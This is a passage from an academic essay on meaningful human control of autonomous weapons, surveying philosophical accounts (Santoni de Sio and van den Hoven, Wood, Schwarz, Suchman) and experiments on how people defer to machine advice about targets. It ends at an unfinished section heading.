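The launch over farmland is objectionable on all three accounts, but they differ about a launch over empty desert. Old photographs matter less there, so Roff and Moyes could accept the munition if there were some way to abort the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it too, provided the commander understood the munition and took responsibility for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want either a person to approve the target or an agreed exception. If the munition flew over the farmland but an operator had a video link and a veto, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the operator could recognise the school in time to act. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the munition even if the operator could, because it is an offensive weapon.

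The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks people who call for human control should first say what the control is for. If it is for safety, humans should be placed where evidence about errors shows they are needed, and a veto that made strikes less accurate would be unjustified. If it is for responsibility, clearly assigning duties before launch may be enough. If it is for respecting the dignity of the people attacked, a human may have to take the last step before a death. Control may also let those affected challenge a decision, or it may only preserve trust in an institution, in which case the appearance of control might suffice. Davidovic (2025) adds in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that workable policies need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can control military AI.

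This helps to explain the desert case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care most about responsibility, which a well-informed commander can take on before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini want safety, criminal accountability and moral agency together, so their standard is the most demanding. Davidovic's question exposes the common shortcut of relying on a signed launch order, which may establish who is responsible for the munition but does nothing to keep it away from the school. The question does not show which account is right, since a commander plausibly owes both safety to the villagers and an answer to the courts.

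### The responsibility gap

Suppose the munition kills pupils at the school although everyone followed the procedures. This may be a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between human actions and the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. If neither the makers nor the users of a machine can predict what it will do after learning, it seems unfair to blame them for what it does.

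In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the worry to weapons by asking who could be blamed for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander gave an order but did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

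The radar munition is an easy case by this standard, since it does not learn and its commander can find out that it ignores schools. A munition with a learned image classifier would be harder, because its errors may surprise even its designers.

Tracing looks for responsibility in earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency has no time to think, and so has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow the right response, or to have somebody else check. If a design fault made the check impossible, the designers are responsible, because they have a duty to make such checks feasible. In the radar case, a commander who never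 asked what the munition could detect would be to blame, but so would a manufacturer that knew the munition confused military and civilian radars and hid this.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition does not guarantee that someone can be held responsible. If no one both understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it, the responsibility gap remains, and they conclude that the weapon was outside meaningful human control. The condition is mainly preventive. It requires an army to train and appoint a suitable person before using the weapon, and that person then has a reason to stop a bad launch.

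One person may not be able to exercise meaningful control alone. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single commander can grasp a responsibility spread across everyone who builds and uses such a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share some of this doubt. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before a deployment, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software.

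Criminal law also poses a difficulty, because a conviction usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. A commander might plead that the weapon made a perceptual error nobody could have expected. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that conscientious commanders use these weapons only where they can identify conditions that make the attack permissible, so a commander who uses one elsewhere is responsible for the harm. This seems right for the desert, but Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that in crowded and changing surroundings commanders may not know enough to judge this. They also reject the idea that the state could compensate the victims instead, because compensation doesn't condemn what a person did, as a criminal conviction does.

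### Is the requirement a ban in disguise?

Wood (2026), a philosopher, objects that some versions of meaningful human control amount to a ban. If meaningful control requires a person to control every individual attack directly, no autonomous weapon can satisfy it, including the missile defences on ships and vehicles that few people oppose. Wood notes that Human Rights Watch openly drew this conclusion in 2016, when it wrote that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control.

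Wood also rejects tracking, using the example of a smart thermostat. The thermostat lowers the temperature in an office to suit an occupant in a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill from the cold. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason for heating the room, but Wood argues that the occupant still controlled it and merely forgot about the colleague. Similarly, a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but is grossly negligent.

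On Wood's own view, people can control an autonomous weapon by setting its limits before launch. For example, the user of an anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers can keep it away from building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. If the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, the weapon extends the user's will.

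Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which a person defers to a machine instead of judging. Decision-support systems are the main example. The United States made a similar argument in 2018 about operators who reflexively approve strikes, but Wood keeps the word "control" and holds that an analyst who merely defers has lost it. This is the most valuable part of Wood's argument because it shows that a rule about who presses the button can favour the worse arrangement.

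Supporters of the requirement have good answers to the charge that it amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants new rules to keep only the worst of these weapons out of use. Amoroso and Tamburrini designed their exceptions partly for the missile defences that Wood wants to protect. Wood counts Roff and Moyes among those whose standard would rule out autonomous weapons, but also quotes a 2024 reply in which Roff denies ever having asked for "direct physical control". Roff says meaningful control concerns the processes and rules that humans create and govern. The 2016 paper partly supports this, since it allows another system to intervene and one attack to include several strikes. The objection therefore succeeds against the strictest campaign wording but not against all three accounts.

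Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also answer the thermostat example. They require more responsiveness where more is at stake, and they let people achieve it by arranging the surroundings, as Wood's user does by launching at night. Their real disagreement with Wood is about carelessness. If a commander forgets about the school, Wood would say that the commander had control and misused it, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the munition was not under meaningful control. Wood's account makes it easier to assign blame, but it is less useful as a safeguard because a negligent launch can still count as controlled, so other rules have to prevent the negligence.

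Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapons, and excludes weapons that learn during a mission. These assumptions are reasonable for a philosophical argument, but a treaty must also cover hurried and badly trained users. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, as Wood notes, but a radar crew could not drive to a school in that time. Wood accepts that longer delays call for more precautions.

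### Command instead of control

Some researchers would keep the word "meaningful" and replace "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that people cannot follow a cyber defence that reacts faster than they can think, or stay alert while an underwater drone crosses an empty ocean for weeks. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a deployment, those responsible would study the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up so that they could think through its decisions. They would then authorise a set of future actions.

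Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue from military doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). In Australian doctrine, control mostly means carrying out orders, while command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Many Western armies also practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues think "control" suggests machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them.

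The proposal suits the radar strike in some ways, because the commander makes the most important decisions before launch, about the area, the time and the acceptable risk. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. Unlike the munition, a lieutenant who learned that the aircraft were no longer coming would see that destroying the radar no longer served a purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

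The medical comparison also has a weakness. Patients who sign an advance directive accept the risk that it will fit their own future situation badly, but commanders would impose that risk on other people. This is a reason to keep some ability to revise a directive after launch, which is hard without a radio link. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet the ethical and legal concerns.

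Changing the noun does not avoid the question of control either. As Roff and Moyes point out, the law holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. Unlike Devitt, Major Matthew Miller keeps the phrase "meaningful human control" and uses command responsibility to define it.

### What the accounts assume about human concepts

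All these proposals assume that the person in control has a sound idea of what a target is, independently of the machine. The political theorist Elke Schwarz has challenged that assumption. If working with software had a lasting effect on the person's idea of a target, each account would face a different problem.

Roff and Moyes require accurate information. When a screen labels a signal "hostile radar", the user needs some criterion of hostility to judge whether the label is accurate. They warn that people can become overconfident in a system, but they set no condition on where the user's criteria come from. A user who learned those criteria from the same screen could meet every condition on their list.

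Tracking compares a machine's behaviour with human reasons, so it can improve either because engineers adjust the machine or because people's reasons change to match its behaviour. Suppose the munition's library lists civilian air-traffic radars as hostile, and after some years the staff regard any powerful transmitter as a target. The munition now responds better to their reasons than before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can partly answer this objection, because they require the machine to respond to the reasons relevant in the circumstances, and the law can settle some of those independently of the staff. The legal definition of a military objective does not change with the habits of one headquarters, but the staff who apply it are the people whose habits have changed. Tracing does not reveal the problem either, since a person can understand the weapon and accept the blame without noticing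 that the idea of a target has shifted.

Of the roles Amoroso and Tamburrini give to human control, the fail-safe role depends most on the operator having concepts independent of the software's. They argue that people are useful because humans and machines make different mistakes. In tests, an image classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle, an error a person would easily catch. An operator who had come to sort objects as the software does would catch fewer of its errors. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control do not account for this. Level 2 counts as high because a person chooses the target, even though software has already suggested the candidates. They also ask for understandable explanations and for training in a system's limits, which should help an operator question a particular recommendation. But an explanation that a vehicle matches the category "military truck" helps less if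 the operator's idea of a military truck came from the software.

Wood's distinction between extending and offloading the will has the same problem. Wood warns that a recommendation seen first can frame all the thinking that follows, but treats this mainly as a danger of decision-support systems. A commander who plans an autonomous attack may have used such systems for years and absorbed their criteria for what counts as a target. The weapon would then faithfully extend the commander's will, including those criteria.

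## The argument that machines change the concepts operators use

Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) that a technology changes what its users attend to, the goals they pursue and how they weigh their choices. She rejects the starting point of most accounts of human control, which treat a weapon as a tool that a person uses well or badly. In an earlier essay on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she uses the telephone as an example. The landline let people talk at a distance, but the smartphone has also changed what people expect of each other and where their attention goes. Schwarz thinks that software for finding and ranking targets may have a similar effect on the people who approve attacks.

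### Schwarz's argument

Schwarz focuses mainly on systems in which a person still has a role, including those where someone approves each strike.

1. A decision to kill is morally meaningful only if the person making it accepts responsibility for it, knows enough to foresee its likely results, and reaches it by their own judgement.
2. People who work with fast computer advice tend to judge automatically. They pass over doubts, fit fragments into a familiar story and fail to notice missing evidence.
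3. The advice comes from a statistical model of past data. The model omits whatever is hard to record as data, and often nobody can follow how it reached a result.
4. Armies adopt these systems for their speed, so people have less and less time to stop and think.
5. These limits reinforce one another, and training cannot reliably remove them.
6. Armies therefore cannot ensure that the conditions in premise 1 are met, and it may be impossible to make human control morally meaningful.

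Premise 1 comes from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, whose work is also the basis for tracking and tracing. For premise 2, Schwarz relies on Noel Sharkey's distinction between deliberate reasoning, which people use for weighty or unfamiliar decisions, and automatic reasoning, which they use for routine ones. An officer who sees the hundredth target of the day in the same format as the first may well treat it as routine.

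Schwarz supports premise 3 by comparing a program with a commander. An operator probably knows something of a commander's background and habits, and can challenge an order to strike that seems to reflect prejudice against an ethnic group. The operator seldom knows anything comparable about a program. Schwarz cites studies in which self-driving car software was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, a fault that a passenger would be unlikely to notice.

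The Phalanx gun, which completes an engagement within seconds, is the clearest example of premise 4. Schwarz adds that predictions also create urgency, because a forecast of an attack prompts people to act before it comes. Her most direct claim that a machine could change a concept is in the 2018 essay, where she suggests that this might affect how people interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify lethal force. An officer who used to call a threat imminent when men were loading a mortar might start to call it imminent when a program forecasts mortar fire for the next day.

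She concedes that training and long experience might overcome some of these limits. But she argues that an operator's understanding of the software may always be out of date because engineers update it so often.

The premises describe tendencies whose strength varies greatly from one use to another. A staff that spends three weeks planning a strike on a bridge has plenty of time to think, while a Phalanx crew has almost none, though there is also little to deliberate about when a missile is flying at the ship. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a person's presence is enough to make control meaningful, but it does not show that meaningful control is impossible in every case. Schwarz says only that she is "doubtful", and still values meaningful human control as a legal concept.

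Most of the argument would also apply to an operator who was hurried, badly informed and too trusting, but whose idea of a civilian had never changed. The claim that machines change operators' concepts therefore needs further support.

### Loss of moral skill

Schwarz also fears a slower effect, a "de-skilling of moral faculties". She cites the scholar Katherine Hayles, who observed that people now remember things and find their way with the help of digital assistants. An officer who receives a list of targets that software has already checked may similarly fall out of practice at noticing what is wrong with a target.

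In a later chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Schwarz argues that people would lose moral agency. She describes this agency as a relation between people, who know that they can hurt one another and that others will judge what they do. A soldier can therefore spare an enemy out of pity, even when the rules permit the shot. Schwarz borrows the term "agency laundering" for inserting a technical system into a decision so that it becomes unclear who is responsible.

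The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that handing some decisions about killing to a machine would spare soldiers a burden on their conscience, and that this would sometimes be the less bad choice. Schwarz notes that drone operators do suffer from post-traumatic stress, but she believes that killing should remain troubling. Their disagreement depends largely on whether distress only harms the soldier or also helps make soldiers hesitate when they should.

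Schwarz does not measure anyone's moral skill before and after they work with such a system, so the loss remains a plausible prediction. Losing a skill is also different from changing a concept. A doctor who has not set a bone for ten years may do it badly but still knows what a fracture is.

### What accuracy leaves out

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman addresses concepts more directly in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*. She argues that military claims about accuracy conflate whether a weapon hits what its crew aimed at with whether they were right to aim at it. A missile may land within a metre of the intended house even though the family inside has nothing to do with the war, and better guidance would not correct the mistake of targeting it.

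Suchman also criticises the military idea of "situational awareness". Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. Armed forces regard it as a precondition for obeying the laws of war. In Suchman's view, the idea depends on the assumption that the enemy already exists, hidden by the "fog of war", and that better sensors will reveal them. She thinks that the sensors and categories help to determine who counts as an enemy.

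Suchman's best evidence is a 2013 article by Letitia Long, who then directed the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial images. Long quoted an engineer from the defence company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, enemies become visible by their actions, and that motion is the first sign of activity. Suchman traces the substitutions in this reasoning: the analyst wants to find enemies, looks for activity instead, treats movement as activity, and has software detect movement as changes between video frames. Software detects these changes well, but unusual movement does not show that someone is an enemy, since a man driving his wife to hospital at three in the morning also moves unusually.

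In her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection, Suchman says that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and people have to judge on the spot how this applies. Suchman told the UN experts in 2016 that machines might never be able to make that judgment. Her forecast seems less likely to be right after a decade of rapid progress in AI, but her point about the definition is still good, as the ICRC's example of the weapons thief shows.

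### The logic of targeting data

Jutta Weber, who studies technology and the media at Paderborn University, examines how data systems produce suspects in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence", 2024). Weber explains that data mining finds correlations without needing to establish causes. It is based on the assumption that past connections will recur. The more data an agency holds, the more correlations it can find, including very unlikely ones, so it always has a reason to collect more.

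One common method treats people as more suspicious the more often they are in touch with a suspect, even if the two are cousins. Searches conducted for the American kill list known as the "disposition matrix" often went two or three steps out from a suspect, and the number of people reached grows quickly with each step. In a hypothetical case where every phone has 50 regular contacts and none of them overlap, one suspect leads to 50 people at the first step and 2,450 more at the second.

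Agencies also fear missing someone, so they use broad search criteria. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, which makes narrow criteria hard to write. Weber reports that the main US terrorist watchlist has doubled in six years to about two million people. She concludes that errors are built into such systems and are not a sign that the technology is young.

This argument is right about the direction of the pressure but somewhat too fatalistic. An agency willing to miss more real suspects can search one step out instead of two, or raise its threshold, as with any classifier.

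### Whose idea of a human

Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that people who call for meaningful human control have in mind a rational, rights-holding individual modelled on Western and usually male ideals. Writers in strategic studies picture a calm calculator who knows military doctrine, while legal writers compare the machine with a disciplined, law-abiding soldier. People who live where armies are most likely to use autonomous weapons appear in the debate as potential victims, but hardly ever as people with opinions about control. Williams found no interest in asking communities that have lived under drones which tasks they would allow autonomous weapons to do, or what standards they would set.

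An operator's idea of a fighter may have been poor before the operator used any software. Suppose armed men meet under the same tree every Thursday. People in the valley know them as the council that settles disputes over water, but an analyst on another continent takes them for a militia. The analyst could make this mistake with or without a computer, and anyone in the valley could correct it.

Williams's complaint about missing voices seems right, and researchers could address it by interviewing the people concerned. The broader claim is harder to assess. Williams regards even some of non-Western governments' arguments in Geneva as confined to a Western frame. But Brazil, Sri Lanka and South Africa, among others, have appealed there to the law of armed conflict, and they may have done so because they value its protections.

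### Four ways a machine could change a concept

If machines do change what people mean by words such as "fighter", there should be some account of how. Four mechanisms seem plausible.

A database, like a classifier, has fixed categories, and its users may start to think in them. Suppose a form for residents of an occupied town offers the choices "fighter", "supporter" and "unknown". A clerk enters a doctor who has treated wounded fighters, finds no suitable choice and picks "supporter". After a thousand entries, the clerk may start to wonder which of the three each person in town is. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, for the first Project Maven software. Suchman asks what those categories were, and what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". The Pentagon has published little that would answer these questions.

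A score can also take the place of a reason. If an analyst suspects a driver because he delivered fertiliser to a certain house, a colleague can reply that the house belongs to a farmer, but the colleague has nothing to reply to if the analyst suspects him because he scored 87. Israel's Lavender system, which scored people as suspected fighters, has made this worry prominent. Analysts might gradually come to use "suspicious" to mean "high-scoring", and no longer feel that anything is missing when nobody can say what the driver did.

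People may stop considering things that nobody measures. A drone's cameras can record that forty men entered a courtyard, stayed for two hours and left in nine vehicles, but not that they had come to mourn a neighbour. Schwarz points out that programs classify chairs and cats well but have more trouble with social relations such as friendship and enmity, which distinguish a funeral from a meeting of fighters. An analyst who works from camera records for years may stop thinking that the purpose of a gathering is relevant.

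Classification can also change the people it describes, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". People react to how they are classified, and their reactions can make the original description out of date. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became better known, patients and therapists learned what to expect from it, and the typical symptoms changed. The effect also applies to people in a war zone, though not to objects such as tanks. If an army treats switching off a phone as the mark of a fighter, fighters may find out and leave their phones on, while frightened villagers switch theirs off before travelling. The same criterion would then pick out different people.

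Mistakenly labeling people as enemies can also create new enemies. *Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) recounts a 2007 US helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters journalists after the crew mistook their cameras for weapons. One journalist's brother, who had no part in the fighting, later told a filmmaker that he was prepared to kill the next American he met.

Suchman makes a more sweeping claim in her work on accuracy, where she questions whether the members of a category such as "Islamic State militants" exist independently of the scheme that classifies them. Taken literally, this goes too far, since the armed group would exist even if no one classified its members. But whether its drivers, its landlords and its fighters' cousins count as members depends heavily on who defines membership.

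### A false record, deference and concept change

Critics of military AI often conflate three kinds of failure, only one of which involves a change in the operator's concepts. Suppose an analyst marks a baker's van as a military vehicle. First, the analyst may have reasoned well from a file that wrongly records that soldiers hired the van last week. Second, the file may be correct, and the analyst would normally call the van civilian but defers to a red box on the screen. Third, the analyst's concept of a military vehicle may have changed to include any van that stops near a barracks, and the analyst would apply it even with the screen switched off.

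Each explanation needs different evidence.

| Explanation | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| False record | Independent evidence contradicts the record, and the person's judgement changes once someone corrects it | An attack on the wrong target, which may have other causes |
| Deference to a machine | The same person judges the same facts differently when the machine's output is hidden | Quick approvals or few rejections, since the advice may be good |
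| Concept change | With correct facts and no machine output, the person sorts new cases differently from before, and continues to do so | Agreement with the machine while it is running |

The watchlist Weber describes is a good example of false records. Tens of thousands of people complained to the US government about being on it. In 98 per cent of those cases, the system had flagged the person only because their name resembled someone else's. A clerk could correct these errors without changing anyone's concept of a terrorist.

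Concept change is the hardest of the three to show because it requires a comparison. An experiment could have 200 trainee analysts sort the same photographs of trucks. Half would then work for three months with software that tends to label canvas-covered trucks as military, and half would work without it. Afterwards, everyone would sort new photographs without software. If both groups called 20 per cent of the covered civilian trucks military at first, and the software group now does so for 45 per cent while the other group stays at 20, the software has probably affected how its users judge. If the difference remains months later, and the analysts defend the canvas cover as a good sign of a military truck, the case for concept change is strong. If it disappears within a day, they had probably only picked up a temporary habit.

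Nobody can run this experiment on a past war, so the evidence is more likely to come from training manuals, changes in written definitions, the reasons staff gave for their decisions, and what they did when the system was down. American signature strikes are a natural case to study because they targeted people by their pattern of behaviour rather than by name. But a new written definition does not by itself show that a machine changed people's concepts. A commander may have widened the meaning of "combatant" for political reasons and had the software built to match. To attribute the change to the machine, one would need evidence that its categories came first and that people then adopted them.

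The three explanations can combine. An analyst may defer to a program for a year, absorb its criteria, and then enter new records that reflect them. Engineers might use those records to train the next version, whose output would seem to match the judgment of experienced staff.

### Objections

Armies have always used maps, files and categories, which raises the question of what AI adds. In Vietnam, US patrols collected information about villagers for the Hamlet Evaluation System, which used IBM mainframes to classify the rural population and predict insurgent activity. The helicopter crew in Baghdad mistook cameras for weapons without using AI. According to Suchman and colleagues, the crew also reported the arrival of a black vehicle of a type they associated with insurgents, when the van was blue.

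Schwarz accepts that advanced armies have long worked inside technical systems, but replies that AI makes the problem considerably worse. An officer can read and dispute a card in a filing cabinet, while the criteria inside a neural network may be impossible to state. Software can also present the same category to thousands of people in a day. These are real differences of degree. The long history of technical systems therefore counts against the idea that human concepts were pure until machines arrived, but it does not show that machines have no effect on them. If anything, it suggests that categories affected what soldiers saw long before AI. A fair test would compare analysts who use AI with analysts who use paper files.

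A related objection is that people design the categories and can revise them. This is true, so the change is not inevitable. But operators rarely design the categories they use, and they usually cannot rewrite the software. Revision also depends on someone noticing that a category is bad, which is less likely if everyone in the office has learned to think in terms of it. Outsiders such as lawyers, journalists and local residents might notice, if they can find out what the categories are. According to Suchman, the US Department of Defense held that all 5,000 documents about Google's work on Project Maven were exempt from freedom of information law. The objection holds if someone independent of the system can inspect its categories, but is much weaker otherwise.

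Defenders of military AI can also say that better data may sharpen a concept. Suppose analysts have treated a certain type of tall antenna as a sign of a command post. A program that compares thousands of images shows that most of these antennas belong to farming cooperatives, and the analysts stop treating them as suspicious. The machine has changed their concept of a command post, and civilians are safer as a result. Machines also do not get tired, angry or vengeful, as Williams notes when summarising the case for them.

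Critics should accept this objection. A concept can change for better or worse, so evidence of change does not by itself show harm. To judge the change, people need a standard that does not come from the machine, such as the legal definition of a military objective or reliable knowledge of what was on the ground. Data about antennas can improve an estimate of where command posts are, but it cannot determine how much doubt about a building should stop an attack.

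The most serious objection is that the claim that machines change operators' concepts may be untestable. Its proponents can say that a program has shaped an operator's mind when the operator agrees with it, and that the influence is more subtle when the operator disagrees. Schwarz, Suchman and Weber do not specify an observation that would prove them wrong, and armies keep most of the relevant records secret.

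The objection succeeds against the broadest version of the claim, that technology always shapes how people think. No result could count against that version, so it gives little guidance about any particular weapon. A test like the truck experiment could disprove the narrower claim that working with a certain system changes how certain people later sort new cases.

Evidence from real wars will usually fall short of an experiment, although insiders can supply some of it. Suchman draws on a study by the researcher Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in the Iraqi province of Anbar. Lindsay found that the unit's targeting process reinforced a narrow view of the province and suited its preference for direct action, such as raids. The study is valuable testimony about the unit's habits, but it did not compare the same people's judgements before and after they used the process,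 so it cannot show that their concept of an enemy changed. A critic who claims that a machine changed an operator's concepts should have to show more than that the operator made a bad decision while using it.

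## Experiments on how people respond to machine judgements

Researchers have tested parts of this claim in laboratories and online. Some experiments measure how much people defer to a machine, while others measure whether people judge new cases differently after working with one, which comes closer to measuring a change in their concepts. Most participants were students or members of the public doing invented tasks, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to machines in general than of how often soldiers make mistakes.

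### Identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and everyone had attended university. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had ten seconds to judge each of five easier aircraft, whose features were partly covered, and seven seconds to judge each of five harder ones, which had one feature completely hidden.

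After each answer, participants received advice and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. Combining these variations gives eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team was unable to reach them, and they could not change their answer. The experimenters randomly assigned a condition to each round.

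For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because there a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. The statistical model in the same paper gives much higher figures, 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. The main reason is that the two calculations divide by different totals. The public's 9.0 per cent is 143 cases out of 1,592 trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, and nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. Dividing by the trials with wrong advice alone gives

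143 / 796 ≈ 18 per cent,

and the same step takes the cadets from 3.9 to about 8 per cent. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Even the higher figures may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could not mislead participants who had already made the same mistake. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did as well in the timed rounds, wrong advice changed a correct answer about a third of the time among the public and about a tenth among the cadets.

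Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. They report it in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the 45 per cent seems to include people who already had the right answer, saw advice that agreed with it and left the answer alone. The figure is again a share of all the trials, so it amounts to about nine in ten of those with correct advice. If 702 people judged five easier aircraft each, with AI advice in four conditions out of nine, there would be about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The researchers therefore probably left out few, if any, of the trials in which the advice agreed with the participant.

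The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. By their account, the warship's crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer.

### Why the cadets may have done better

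The cadets knew more about AI than the public, scoring nearly twice as high on a short quiz, and were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own model gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because after controlling for group, neither knowledge of AI, trust in it, nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

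The cadets did better, but their training may not have been the reason. They all attended one selective American academy, and the 236 who took part, out of 529 invited, had volunteered for a little course credit. They also took part in May 2025, whereas the public took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used an AI chatbot.

Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It usually would be outside an experiment, but here the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a description, as an officer does when relying on a manufacturer's account of its own tests.

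The 702 members of the public came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The study compared people's background in AI (what they knew, had heard and had used) with how often they switched after AI advice. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

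A person who switches answers may be correcting a mistake on good advice, so switching is not in itself an error. The estimate for the best-informed people is also based on few participants, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. They were right in nearly 70 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with about 50 per cent for those with little background. If the curve is correct, a brief introduction to AI could leave operators more inclined to defer than no introduction. An army that relies on short courses would do well to check this.

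Neither study tested omissions, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them and a question to answer. An air-defence operator whose screen shows nothing has to notice that something is missing, and the experiments provide no estimate of how often people manage that.

### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred far more in a task that left them unsure of what they had seen. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to imagine operating an armed drone, and reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol meaning enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had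 carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot answered at random, and it warned participants in its opening speech that it could be wrong. Participants nevertheless reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them in the first experiment (135 people), and in 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). In the first experiment, 72 per cent of participants' initial answers were right, but only 54 per cent of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, the figures were 65 and 41 per cent, the latter below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

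The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid. Ordinary targeting software might therefore have much the same influence. Participants' confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

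Not all of this is automation bias, because the symbol had disappeared and participants had only their memory to compare with the robot's answer. Someone who is half sure of an answer and believes the robot sees better acts reasonably by switching. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without evidence. An analyst with a recording could replay it, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures.

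More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. A machine that follows a fixed threshold has no such reluctance unless its designers build in an equivalent.

These experiments also cast doubt on a safeguard an army might adopt, requiring analysts to record their own judgement before they see the software's. Holbrook and colleagues mention a similar idea, a compulsory period of thought before the AI's recommendation appears. They list it among several techniques of a kind that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants, like the cadets, had already committed to an answer when the advice came, and many abandoned it. Recording a first judgement would at least let an army measure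 how often its analysts change their judgement after seeing the software's.

The wording of an output may also affect how much people trust it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a target-labelling experiment in which participants distrusted the software most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported that it had "marked" the target. The researchers conjecture that "thinks" makes people wonder why. The software's degree of autonomy also differed between the two conditions, so the wording may not be the cause.

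### Judgements that drift towards the machine's

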